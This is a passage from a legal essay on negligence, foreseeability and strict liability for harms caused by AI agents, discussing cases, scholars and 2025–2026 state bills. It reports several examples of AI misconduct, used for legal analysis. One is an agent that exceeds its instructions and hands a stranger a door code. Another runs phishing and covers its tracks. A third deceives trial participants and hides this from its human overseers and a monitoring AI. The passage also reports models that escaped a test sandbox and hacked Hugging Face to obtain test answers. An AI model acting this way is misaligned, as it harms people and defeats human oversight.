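*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) shows how constructive foresight works. The wooden spokes of a wheel on MacPherson's Buick crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, and nobody claimed that Buick knew about the defect. But there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found it, and Buick hadn't made one. Judge Cardozo held Buick liable. He also rejected the rule that a manufacturer generally owed care only to its direct customers, which would have defeated MacPherson's claim because he had bought the car from a dealer. Abungu treats the case as a turning point because Cardozo based the duty to MacPherson on the foreseeability of his injury.

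The same rule would excuse an AI developer if a danger was unknowable, but not if the developer failed to look for it. This seems a fair compromise, since nobody can take precautions against a danger they could not have discovered.

Several scholars doubt that a foreseeability test works for AI. Abungu summarizes Yavar Bathaee's argument that if the people who built a system can't foresee what it will do, it makes little sense to expect a reasonable person to. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that some AI systems do not meet the legal requirement of foreseeability. They cite Karnow, who thinks autonomous robots interact with their surroundings in such complicated ways that neither their actions nor the resulting harms are foreseeable in the sense courts require. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose compensating victims in such cases through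 guarantee schemes funded at least partly by the AI industry.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that developers and users can avoid responsibility by pointing to an agent's independence. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy vast amounts of copyrighted material that nobody told them to copy. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine how such a system pursues goals, makes predictions and limits harm, and use this as evidence of the human choices behind it. A system's predictions seem to be fairly weak evidence of what its developer foresaw, though, because they might show that a danger was predictable but not that anyone at the company predicted it.

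Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks foreseeability is a much smaller problem than it looks, because negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. For example, the developer of a program that looks for tumors in medical scans can't predict which tumors it will miss, but can measure how often it misses them. If it misses three in a hundred, the developer can be almost certain that a hospital using it for thousands of cancer patients will eventually fail to treat someone in time. A court can then decide whether relying on the program was a reasonable risk. Herbosch makes this argument mainly about the people who use AI systems, but it applies at least as well to developers, who are often better placed to measure the error rate. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, similarly concludes that existing tort rules, including those on foreseeability, are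 flexible enough to deal with harm from AI.

The harms of a general-purpose agent are harder to foresee than those of a tumor detector. Herbosch's argument relies on the AI systems he discusses being limited to specific tasks, so that their mistakes lead to recognizable harms such as wrong diagnoses or car crashes. He concedes that more general AI could behave in ways that make even the category of harm unpredictable, and that the distinction between specialized and general AI will blur as agents take on more kinds of work. By 2026 it had blurred a good deal. The agents that Abungu describes can book flights, operate websites and desktop programs, and coordinate other agents. Because these agents have no single job, their developers can't list the likely harms just by looking at what the agent is for.

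A developer can foresee some of a system's effects without knowing exactly how the system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, but they could learn about its side effects by observing patients. A developer can likewise learn a lot about an agent by observing what it does, though less about how the agent will behave in situations the developer hasn't tested.

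### How generally to describe the harm

Even if the parties agree about what a developer could have predicted, they may disagree about whether that includes the injury that occurred. Almost any injury is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough, and almost none is foreseeable in full detail, so plaintiffs describe the injury in general terms while defendants describe the exact chain of events. The table applies this generality problem to the hospital case, with some details added.

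| Description of the death | Could a reasonable developer have foreseen it? |
| --- | --- |
| An AI agent made a mistake and someone died | Yes, for almost any agent with real responsibilities |
| A scheduling agent delayed an urgent operation | Yes, if the developer knew that hospitals would use it |
| The agent gave too little priority to patients with incomplete records | Probably, if it tested the agent on realistic records |
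| The agent misread a blank field during a software update on a busy night and moved this patient down the list | Almost certainly not |

All four descriptions are true, so a court can't choose between them on the facts alone. OpenAI has made a version of this argument as a defendant, saying that it could not have known a particular user's plans.

The best-known case on unforeseeable harm is *The Wagon Mound* (1961), which reached the Privy Council on appeal from Australia. The crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship refuelling in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a nearby wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, asked about the oil and decided it was safe to continue. About two days later, molten metal apparently set fire to cotton waste floating on the water. The waste ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the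 wharf.

The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, which it did. Under an earlier English rule, that would have made them liable for the fire too, because a careless defendant was liable for all the direct consequences of its carelessness. The Privy Council rejected that rule and held that a defendant is liable only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Fire was a different kind of damage from fouling, so the wharf's owners lost.

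The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire later sued, and in 1966 the Privy Council decided in their favor. This time the evidence showed that a ship's engineer should have recognized a small but real risk of fire. The wharf's owners had a reason not to look for such evidence, because if the fire was foreseeable, they had been careless to resume welding, which would have defeated their own claim. This is partly why the same fire was unforeseeable in the first case and foreseeable in the second.

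In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), the Supreme Court of Mississippi took a much broader view. A young employee was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a small room where a gas heater burned with an open flame. A rat ran out of a machine, its fur soaked in gasoline vapor, and went under the heater. The rat caught fire and ran back to the machine, causing an explosion that killed the employee.

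The court held the employer liable even though nobody could have predicted the rat. The employer was careless to allow gasoline and an open flame in the same room. Anyone could have foreseen an explosion, so liability didn't depend on what set it off.

The two decisions can be reconciled because the operators of the *Wagon Mound* had no reason to expect any fire, while Daniels's employer had good reason to expect an explosion, though not the way it started. A defendant can therefore escape liability if the kind of harm was unforeseeable, but usually not if only the way it happened was unforeseeable.

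Courts can disagree about what counts as a detail. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the resulting explosion. The House of Lords held that burns from the lamp were foreseeable and that the explosion was just an unexpected way of getting burned. A year later, the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing*, where a cover had fallen into a vat of extremely hot liquid and caused an unexpected chemical eruption that burned a worker. The judges thought an eruption was different in kind from the splash that people might have foreseen. It is hard to see why the explosion was a detail but the eruption was not.

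In another of Abungu's examples, an AI agent that controls household devices unexpectedly turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep, and something nearby catches fire. This is close to *United Novelty*, with a software error in place of the rat. Everyone knows that unattended stoves start fires, so if the developer was careless in letting the agent use one unsupervised, it shouldn't matter what led the agent to turn it on.

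Suppose instead that a woman asks an AI agent to reduce her household bills. Without telling her, it advertises her spare room, accepts a lodger and sends him the code to her front door. He attacks her. The developer knew that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but had been thinking about unwanted purchases and canceled insurance. The developer would rely on *The Wagon Mound*, arguing that an assault is as different from a financial loss as a fire is from a dirty slipway. The woman would say that the foreseeable danger was an agent making important arrangements without permission, such as giving a stranger her door code. Both descriptions seem reasonable, and neither case gives a court a way to choose between them.

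Some newer papers on AI propose looking beyond foreseeability. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists foreseeability alongside how much control people had over the agent, what they authorized, how much they relied on it and how far it departed from its assigned task. The lodger case is striking mainly because the agent departed so far from its task. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, would have courts ask whether unpredictable behavior could cause serious harm in the setting where people use the system, and whether a human could override it. A court can answer these questions without deciding whether anyone could have predicted the behavior itself.

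### Abungu's proposal

Abungu agrees that courts should describe harm broadly, but thinks other scholars haven't fully explained why courts should do so for AI. Abungu argues that they should because developers are responsible for the unpredictability. The proposal covers only personal injuries caused by agents that can at least manage a sequence of steps toward a goal set by a human.

The argument begins with what computer scientists call abstraction, which means deciding which features of a problem to include in a design and which to ignore. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. AI developers make similar choices. They could use simple decision trees or explicit rules, which people can inspect fairly easily, but they generally choose large neural networks because these are more accurate or can do more.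 They also choose to let a system learn its own strategies by rewarding it for good results, so they don't specify what it will do in every situation. On this view, an AI agent is opaque and independent because its developer gave up some understanding and control in exchange for better performance.

Abungu argues that it would then be unfair for the developer to escape liability because it couldn't understand or control the agent. Courts have sometimes dealt with a similar problem by shifting the burden of proof. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw what happened. A lifeguard might have saved them, and would at least have been a witness, so the California Supreme Court put the burden on the motel to show that its failure hadn't caused the deaths.

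The proposal itself concerns duty, and Abungu divides American courts into three groups according to how they decide it:

- Courts in states such as Oregon effectively assume that the harm was foreseeable for the purpose of duty. They would not need to change anything.
- Courts in states such as Iowa and Nebraska presume that a duty exists but allow reasons of policy to defeat it. They should accept such reasons only in extraordinary circumstances, for example where national security is at stake.
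- Courts in states such as New York look closely at the facts of each case. They should instead treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the defendant's agent. (Misalignment means that an agent acts against what people intend or value.)

In the hospital case, a judge who looks closely at the facts might accept that nobody could have foreseen how the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data. The family would then lose without a trial. Under the proposal, the judge would ask only whether the patient suffered a personal injury because the agent malfunctioned or was misaligned. The case would go ahead, and the developer could still argue to a jury that it had taken reasonable care or that the harm was too remote, because Abungu would leave the rules on breach and proximate cause unchanged.

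The argument about developers' choices is only partly convincing. Abungu answers one objection, that every major developer uses these methods, by pointing out that an industry's customs can be unreasonable. But a developer probably couldn't build an agent with similar abilities out of decision trees. The realistic alternative may be a much less useful product or none at all, and Abungu accepts that the risks of these design choices are inseparable from the benefits. A deliberate choice also isn't necessarily careless, since someone who chooses to drive accepts some danger to pedestrians without being negligent.

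A developer can owe a duty of care without having been careless. Drivers owe pedestrians a duty of care simply because driving puts pedestrians at risk. A company that releases an agent knowing it can't fully predict the agent's behavior is in a similar position, and it can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen that the agent might do something unexpected.

A more serious problem is that the developer can make the same argument again at the proximate cause stage. Abungu believes the rules on proximate cause are already fair to plaintiffs, but also reports that most courts look at the specific injury to the specific plaintiff at that stage, and that a plaintiff can lose because of an unexpected chain of events. The hospital agent's developer would allege exactly that kind of chain. Abungu's proposal would give the family a valuable chance to put its case to a jury, but it doesn't solve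 the generality problem.

Other scholars would loosen the requirement at different points. Herbosch discusses it mainly as part of breach. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to read foreseeability broadly when they decide proximate cause. A developer could then be liable if it could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Weil's position would help the woman with the lodger more directly, because she is most likely to lose on proximate cause. But Weil doesn't think broad foreseeability is enough, because plaintiffs would still have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, which summarizes his work, he warns that they will find this extremely difficult.

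### Taking foreseeability out of duty

If nearly every injury from an agent is foreseeable for the purpose of duty, judges might as well stop considering foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists. The Third Restatement recommends this for negligence in general. Under its section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. A judge can make an exception for a category of cases, but has to justify it with a principle or policy. The jury normally decides whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm in a particular case.

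Jonathan Cardi, a torts scholar, defended this approach in "Purging Foreseeability" (2005). One reason is that foreseeability depends on the facts, and juries are supposed to decide disputed facts. A judge who calls a harm unforeseeable and finds no duty may really be deciding that the defendant was careful enough. Such a ruling can also hide an unexplained policy decision. Cardi's later survey, which Abungu describes, suggests that courts disagree about what has to be foreseeable. They were split fairly evenly among the harm, the harm to the particular plaintiff, the risk, and foreseeability in general.

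Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to imposing a duty without regard to foreseeability. They think it is too demanding, and point out that nobody will take extra precautions against a harm they can't foresee. Abungu replies that the Restatement only moves foreseeability from duty to breach and proximate cause, where it still limits liability. This seems right. Abungu also suggests that a wider duty might encourage developers to build more transparent systems, which would reduce even dangers they can't specifically predict. That is possible, but a developer that expects to win on breach would have little reason to build them.

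A better argument for keeping foreseeability in duty is that trials are expensive. A judge who can dismiss a far-fetched claim early saves money and stops plaintiffs from using the threat of a trial to extract a settlement. Under the Restatement, a judge can still dismiss a claim if no reasonable jury could find that the defendant was careless, but normally only after the parties have collected evidence. This may help injured people, since much of the evidence about AI systems is inside the companies.

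For AI agents, the Restatement and Abungu's proposal would usually lead to the same result. The Restatement is tidier because judges don't have to call something foreseeable when they have hardly examined whether anyone could have foreseen it. Abungu's proposal may be easier to adopt, since courts in states like New York would only have to make an exception for one technology, whereas adopting the Restatement would mean changing the law for every negligence case. Ramakrishnan would also have courts expand the duty of care. His abstract in The ALI Adviser lists several ways a developer might cause serious harm, including using a model internally, failing to protect it from theft and releasing it openly.

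Some courts may reach the same result without any reform. Fathom, which writes about AI governance, describes a case where a court let a negligence claim proceed against a chatbot's developers. The claim alleged that they knew about the product's inherent risks and therefore created a foreseeable risk by releasing it. Here, the developers' actual foresight serves as evidence that the risk was foreseeable, but only at a very general level.

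### Whether everything becomes foreseeable

Almost any injury that an agent could cause would involve misuse, misalignment or malfunction. If developers only have to foresee these broad categories, then they all foresee nearly every injury. Suppose one company tests its scheduling agent on realistic hospital records, discovers that it neglects patients with missing information, and fixes the problem. Its competitor runs no tests and releases an agent with the same flaw. Both companies knew that agents malfunction, so foresight defined this broadly can't distinguish the careful company from the careless one.

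A broad description of the risk causes few problems if courts use it only to decide duty. Good and bad drivers owe the same duty of care, and courts distinguish between them when deciding breach. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same foreseeable dangers.

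A jury deciding breach needs a narrower description of the risk, because nobody can apply the Hand formula to "malfunction" in general. The plaintiff has to identify a specific danger, such as a scheduling agent neglecting patients with missing information. The two companies then look very different, because a reasonable developer would have found that danger by testing, and the competitor never looked for it. A company might also have known of the danger but misjudged its size, in which case foreseeability alone won't decide breach.

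The precaution that the developer left out can also help a court choose the right description for proximate cause. In Zipursky's example of the loaded gun, the reason to keep the gun from the child was the danger of a shooting. In *United Novelty*, keeping gasoline away from the flame would have guarded against an explosion, whatever started it. In the hospital case, the missing precaution might be a rule that a doctor must approve any delay to an urgent operation. Such a rule would protect patients from bad scheduling decisions, so it doesn't matter whether a blank field or something else confused the agent.

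The lodger case remains difficult, but the dispute is now narrowed to which precaution the developer should have taken. If it should have required permission before the agent gave anyone access to the house, an assault by a stranger is one of the obvious risks that precaution would guard against. If it should have required permission only for large payments, the assault probably falls outside the risk. A jury can decide which precaution was reasonable by considering what the developer knew, and could have found out, about how people would use the agent.

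This method works less well when the plaintiff argues that the company should not have released the agent at all. Withholding the agent would have prevented every injury it caused, so the precaution doesn't help narrow the description of the risk. The court would have to ask which dangers made the release unreasonable, and the developer would again have an incentive to describe them as narrowly as possible.

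## The case for strict liability, where neither precautions nor foresight decides

A plaintiff who argues that a company should never have released its AI agent is asking the court to judge the whole activity, as well as how carefully the company carried it out. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants courts to read foreseeability broadly, doubts that they will judge the whole activity. He would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable for some kinds of harm, so that a plaintiff would not have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take.

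### Why Weil thinks negligence falls short

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver should have taken a lighter car. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, asking whether a developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all when people knew so little about making it safe.

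Economists describe this as the difference between care and activity levels. A driver's care is how safely she drives, and her activity level is how much. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for her accidents, so liability gives her no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, she pays for every accident she causes, which gives her a reason to skip trips that aren't worth the risk.

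A developer that knows its safeguards sometimes fail, but has no better ones, is in the same position as the careful driver. In another of Weil's examples, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way to make money is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks. The victims can't blame the user, who couldn't have known. To win against the developer, they would have to identify a specific precaution that would have stopped the agent, and there may not be one. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that negligence "has no purchase" on emergent behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent.

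A real example occurred that month. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Weil writes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test.

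If an OpenAI employee had done this to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable however carefully it had hired and trained that person. But the law doesn't treat a model as an employee, so if Hugging Face sued, which seemed unlikely, it would have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless. Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI should not have reduced the safeguards. He isn't sure this would succeed, because testing a less restricted model has benefits.

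Weil's view seems slightly too pessimistic. A jury might also decide that a company testing its models' ability to break into computers should have built a more secure test environment. OpenAI could reply that nobody knew about the flaw, and Hugging Face would then need experts and internal records to show that a careful company would have planned for unknown flaws. Weil is probably right that fault would be hard to prove, but that doesn't mean negligence law can't apply.

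Weil also thinks that strict liability would encourage safety research. Reasonable care doesn't require unproven new methods, so a developer gains little in court by inventing a better safeguard. Under strict liability, the developer would save money whenever the safeguard prevented an injury. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to work out what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

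### Abnormally dangerous activities

The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's coal mine. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of dynamite. Builders need it for tunnels and mines, but debris will sometimes land in the wrong place however careful they are.

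The Second Restatement lists six factors for courts to weigh: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and how valuable it is to the community. The Third Restatement requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

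Developers have admitted that they don't fully understand their own models, which makes it easier to argue that AI qualifies for strict liability. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) relies on such admissions to make that argument. But courts often conclude that reasonable care would have been enough to prevent the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic and flammable chemical leaked from a railroad tank car near Chicago. The Seventh Circuit refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it, because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented the leak. Judge Posner wrote that strict liability is useful when care can't prevent an accident, because it then encourages people to move the activity elsewhere or do less of it.

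An AI developer could similarly argue that a court should apply negligence because better safeguards would have made the model safe. This argument would be awkward for a developer that had left those safeguards out.

Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them. For example, courts have said that selling guns isn't abnormally dangerous because the danger comes from misuse. He also expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread, which would make it harder to call their development uncommon. Weil could answer that only a few companies train the most powerful models. But the Third Restatement's comments treat power lines and gas mains as common, even though few companies operate them, because most people are connected to them. A court could easily treat AI the same way.

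A legislature could avoid these problems by making developers strictly liable only for particular capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundaries would be hard to draw. An ability to attack critical infrastructure without human help seems abnormally dangerous, but an ability to find flaws in sophisticated software, or in simple software, is a less clear case. He thinks the only sensible way to decide is to ask how much harm each ability is likely to cause, which a jury would do anyway in a negligence case. This objection is stronger against judges drawing the line than against legislatures, which often set somewhat arbitrary limits.

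Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would ask who can reduce the residual risk and who can insure against it. Logue would not make companies strictly liable for AI financial advice, because they can't control the market and a crash would hurt many customers at once, which makes the losses uninsurable. A worm that spread through thousands of hospitals could also produce too many claims for an insurer to pay. But a developer has much more control over its model than a financial adviser has over the stock market.

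### Whether releasing a model can be careless

Ramakrishnan's main reply to Weil is that negligence already covers the decision to release a dangerous model. One can describe that decision as too much of a risky activity or as a lack of care in developing and releasing models. He thinks the second description is more natural, but argues that a court can find the developer negligent under either.

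He relies partly on *Bolton v. Stone* (1951). A batsman at a Manchester cricket club hit a ball out of the ground, and it struck Bessie Stone on the road outside. Players had hit balls into the road about six times in thirty years, so the club knew this could happen. The House of Lords held that the risk was so small that a reasonable person could ignore it, so Stone lost. But Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all." He also said that courts should not consider how difficult it would be to remove the risk. By that reasoning, a developer could not excuse a substantial risk by saying that no better safeguards were available.

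*Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) concerned Redux, a diet drug that came off the market in 1997. A woman who had taken it later died of a lung disease, and her estate sued. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone." The duty could therefore range from warning people about a drug to not selling it at all.

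These cases show that a court can treat withholding a product as a precaution, but they help AI plaintiffs less than Ramakrishnan suggests. Lord Reid was describing a case he didn't have to decide. Few AI models would also fail the test in *Lance*, since even a dangerous model is useful to somebody. A plaintiff would usually have to persuade a court to go further and hold that a model was too dangerous to release even though many people benefited from it. Ramakrishnan finds some support for this in the Second Restatement, under which courts weigh the size of a risk against the social value of the defendant's conduct.

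A judge might also dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. Under the Third Restatement's comments, a court may consider doing so when a plaintiff argues that merely manufacturing a product was negligent. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes reject such claims because they doubt their own competence or don't want to challenge ordinary social norms. He thinks AI is different because people generally accept the risks of driving, even when a driver takes a longer route for the view, but have not accepted that companies may release systems with a significant risk of dangerous behavior. He also notes that juries receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, which don't distinguish between care and activity levels.

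Ramakrishnan also relies on his finding that no developer had pleaded that its model's behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks a developer that admitted it could not reduce a serious danger would invite punitive damages. The finding is useful but limited evidence, because many of the early suits concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged people to kill themselves, and there are known safeguards against that. A company sued over unfamiliar behavior might defend itself differently.

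Plaintiffs may only have to argue that a developer should have delayed the wide release of its model, not that it should have kept the model off the market. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected organizations, including some that look after critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Someone injured by another company's model could argue that the company should have done the same. A jury would probably see this as an ordinary precaution with a cost, like putting a radio on a tug.

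### The benefits of releasing a model

Whether withholding a model counts as a precaution matters most when the developer has already installed every safeguard worth its cost. Suppose three companies have done this, and each of their models would still cause $500 million of expected harm. Suppose also that each company can pay for any harm it causes and cares only about money, and that courts make no mistakes. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars.

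| | Medical diagnosis model | Voice-cloning app | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's profit before liability | 400 | 300 | 900 |
| Benefit to everyone else | 1,600 | 100 | 200 |
| Expected harm | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Do the benefits exceed the harm? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Negligence, if withholding isn't a precaution | Released | Released | Released |
| Negligence, if withholding is a precaution | Released | Withheld | Released |
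| Strict liability | Withheld | Withheld | Released |

If withholding doesn't count as a precaution, the voice-cloning company can release an app that does more harm than good, and the victims get no compensation. This is Weil's complaint about negligence. If withholding does count, negligence produces the best decision in all three cases, which supports Ramakrishnan. Strict liability stops the voice-cloning app, but it also stops the diagnosis model, because its developer would pay for all the harm while keeping only a fifth of the benefit.

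However, negligence does well here only if the jury counts benefits to people who aren't part of the lawsuit. If it considered only the diagnosis company's profit, it would wrongly decide that releasing the model was careless. Perry found that courts rarely consider people outside the lawsuit, so this mistake is a real danger. Strict liability has the advantage that nobody has to estimate the benefits in court.

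Strict liability also compensates the people whom the coding agent injures. Under negligence, they receive nothing because the company was right to release the agent, even though it knew that some people would suffer. It seems unfair for them to bear the losses from a product that benefits others. An English judge made a similar argument in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam-powered road engine set fire to a haystack. He said that if the engine was profitable, its owner could afford to pay for the damage, and if its profits couldn't cover the damage, it "ought to be suppressed."

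Ramakrishnan objects that some valuable products can't earn enough to pay for the harm they cause. He cites research suggesting that liability probably drove some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. General-purpose AI models may be especially vulnerable to this problem because developers can't charge for many of the models' benefits.

Weil would deal with this by subsidizing the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, the diagnosis company would release its model under strict liability if it received a subsidy of slightly more than $100 million. Weil also argues that strict liability may not reduce the benefits much, since developers can often make their systems safer without making them much less useful. He thinks letting developers avoid paying for harm is a badly targeted way to reward innovation.

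Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer trains its model. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most want to avoid an accidental overdose, but a few want to harm themselves. A developer that is strictly liable for self-harm has a reason to make the chatbot refuse all such questions, however large its subsidy. To change that, the government would have to pay the developer for giving particular kinds of answers, and a legislature would probably struggle to design such a scheme well.

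This is a strong argument against making developers strictly liable for everything their models do, but a weaker one against narrower proposals. If developers were liable only for large-scale disasters, they would have much less reason to make chatbots refuse questions about medicine.

### Damages for near-catastrophes

Limiting strict liability to disasters creates another problem, because liability deters developers less when a disaster would bankrupt them anyway. Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. If a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the court would award punitive damages for the larger risk.

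He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from the humans in charge and from another AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and 100 of them sue for $100,000 each. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. The calculation is then:

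- Compensation is 100 × $100,000 = $10 million.
- The expected harm from the catastrophe is 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.
- Divided among the participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages.

Weil admits that current law is a serious obstacle. He would have to persuade courts to stop requiring malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Courts are also reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and in this example the punitive damages are 200 times larger. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Ten years earlier, in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, it had upheld a $10 million award where actual damages were only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007)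 it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Almost everyone in danger from an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit, so Weil's awards might well be unconstitutional even if a state changed its rules.

A jury also can't easily tell a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.02% chance, and the difference here would be worth $1.8 billion. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk requires such estimates, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. That hindsight may help, but a shocking failure could also lead a jury to exaggerate the danger.

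Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, the damages a developer expects to pay might be too low. If only one in ten systems that create this risk causes a smaller accident first, a developer deciding whether to deploy one would expect to pay about $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. A court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, but that would make the constitutional problem worse. Weil acknowledges that his approach works poorly if these smaller accidents are rare, though he sees no strong reason to expect that they will be.

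Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that some of the punitive damages could go into an AI safety fund. He would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough or raised the money to insure itself. In practice, the insurer would often decide whether withholding the model was a reasonable precaution.

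Other supporters of strict liability would limit how much a developer has to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions a proposal for strict but limited liability covering a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a similar system for American nuclear power, requiring operators to buy insurance but limiting their liability, so the public bears the largest losses. Weil opposes copying this for AI. He says regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so developers should have to worry about even the worst outcomes.

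### The Rhode Island and New York bills

Two states have considered bills that would introduce a narrower kind of strict liability. Weil helped design the first, a 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill. Its sponsor, Senator Victoria Gu, told What's Up Newp (2025) that it was about accidental harms, when an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended.

The latest version is the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (H 8052, 2026). It would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, if its system caused an injury by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. The developer would not be liable under this rule if the user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or carelessly caused it. The victims of the phishing agent could recover from the developer because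 the user was innocent. The hospital patient could not use the bill against the developer whose system helped a criminal write a worm, because the criminal intended the harm.

The bill would also exclude many of the cases that worry Ramakrishnan. He argues, for example, that a developer should not automatically pay when a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Under H 8052, the developer would have a complete defense if the chatbot met the standard of care for a human doing the same job.

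Precautions and foresight therefore still matter, but the court applies them to the system's conduct. In the case of the agent that let a stranger into a woman's home while trying to reduce her bills, a jury applying ordinary negligence would ask what the developer should have foreseen. Under H 8052, it would ask whether a careful human assistant would have realized that giving a lodger the door code without telling the woman was dangerous. That question seems much easier to answer, and the woman would probably win.

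H 8052, the 2026 bill, is meant to help victims but could leave some worse off. An earlier version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), let developers use the human standard of care as a defense only against strict liability. H 8052 extends this defense to liability under existing law. Suppose a developer releases a tumor detector without testing it, and it misses a tumor that a competent doctor might also have missed. Today the patient could argue that the developer was negligent not to test it. Under H 8052 the developer could escape liability completely.

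On March 26, 2026, a House committee recommended holding H 8052 for further study, according to BillTrack50. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists a House bill with the same purpose among those that failed that session.

New York's version is *Assembly Bill A8833* (New York State Senate, 2025), introduced by Assembly member Alex Bores. It covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceed a threshold of computing power. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would make their developers strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using the system. Weil would treat these people differently from users because developers already have some incentive to protect users, who can switch to a competitor if dissatisfied, while strangers have no such influence. The bill also includes the human standard of care, but only as a defense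 to strict liability. It returned to committee in January 2026 and will lapse at the end of the year if the legislature doesn't pass it.

### How foresight returns

Strict liability is usually still limited by foresight or something close to it. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), noise and vibration from a company's blasting more than two miles away frightened mother mink on a farm into killing their kittens. The Washington Supreme Court refused to hold the company strictly liable. Blasting is abnormally dangerous because of flying debris and damaging vibrations, and the court did not consider frightening mink part of that danger.

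Plaintiffs suing AI developers could face the same problem. If a court decided that a model was abnormally dangerous because it could help terrorists make a virus, someone harmed by following its bad medical advice could not rely on strict liability. The court would have to decide which risks made the model abnormally dangerous and how broadly to describe them, which raises the generality problem again.

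The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group published in July, avoids some of this by defining the harm. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, and make developers strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

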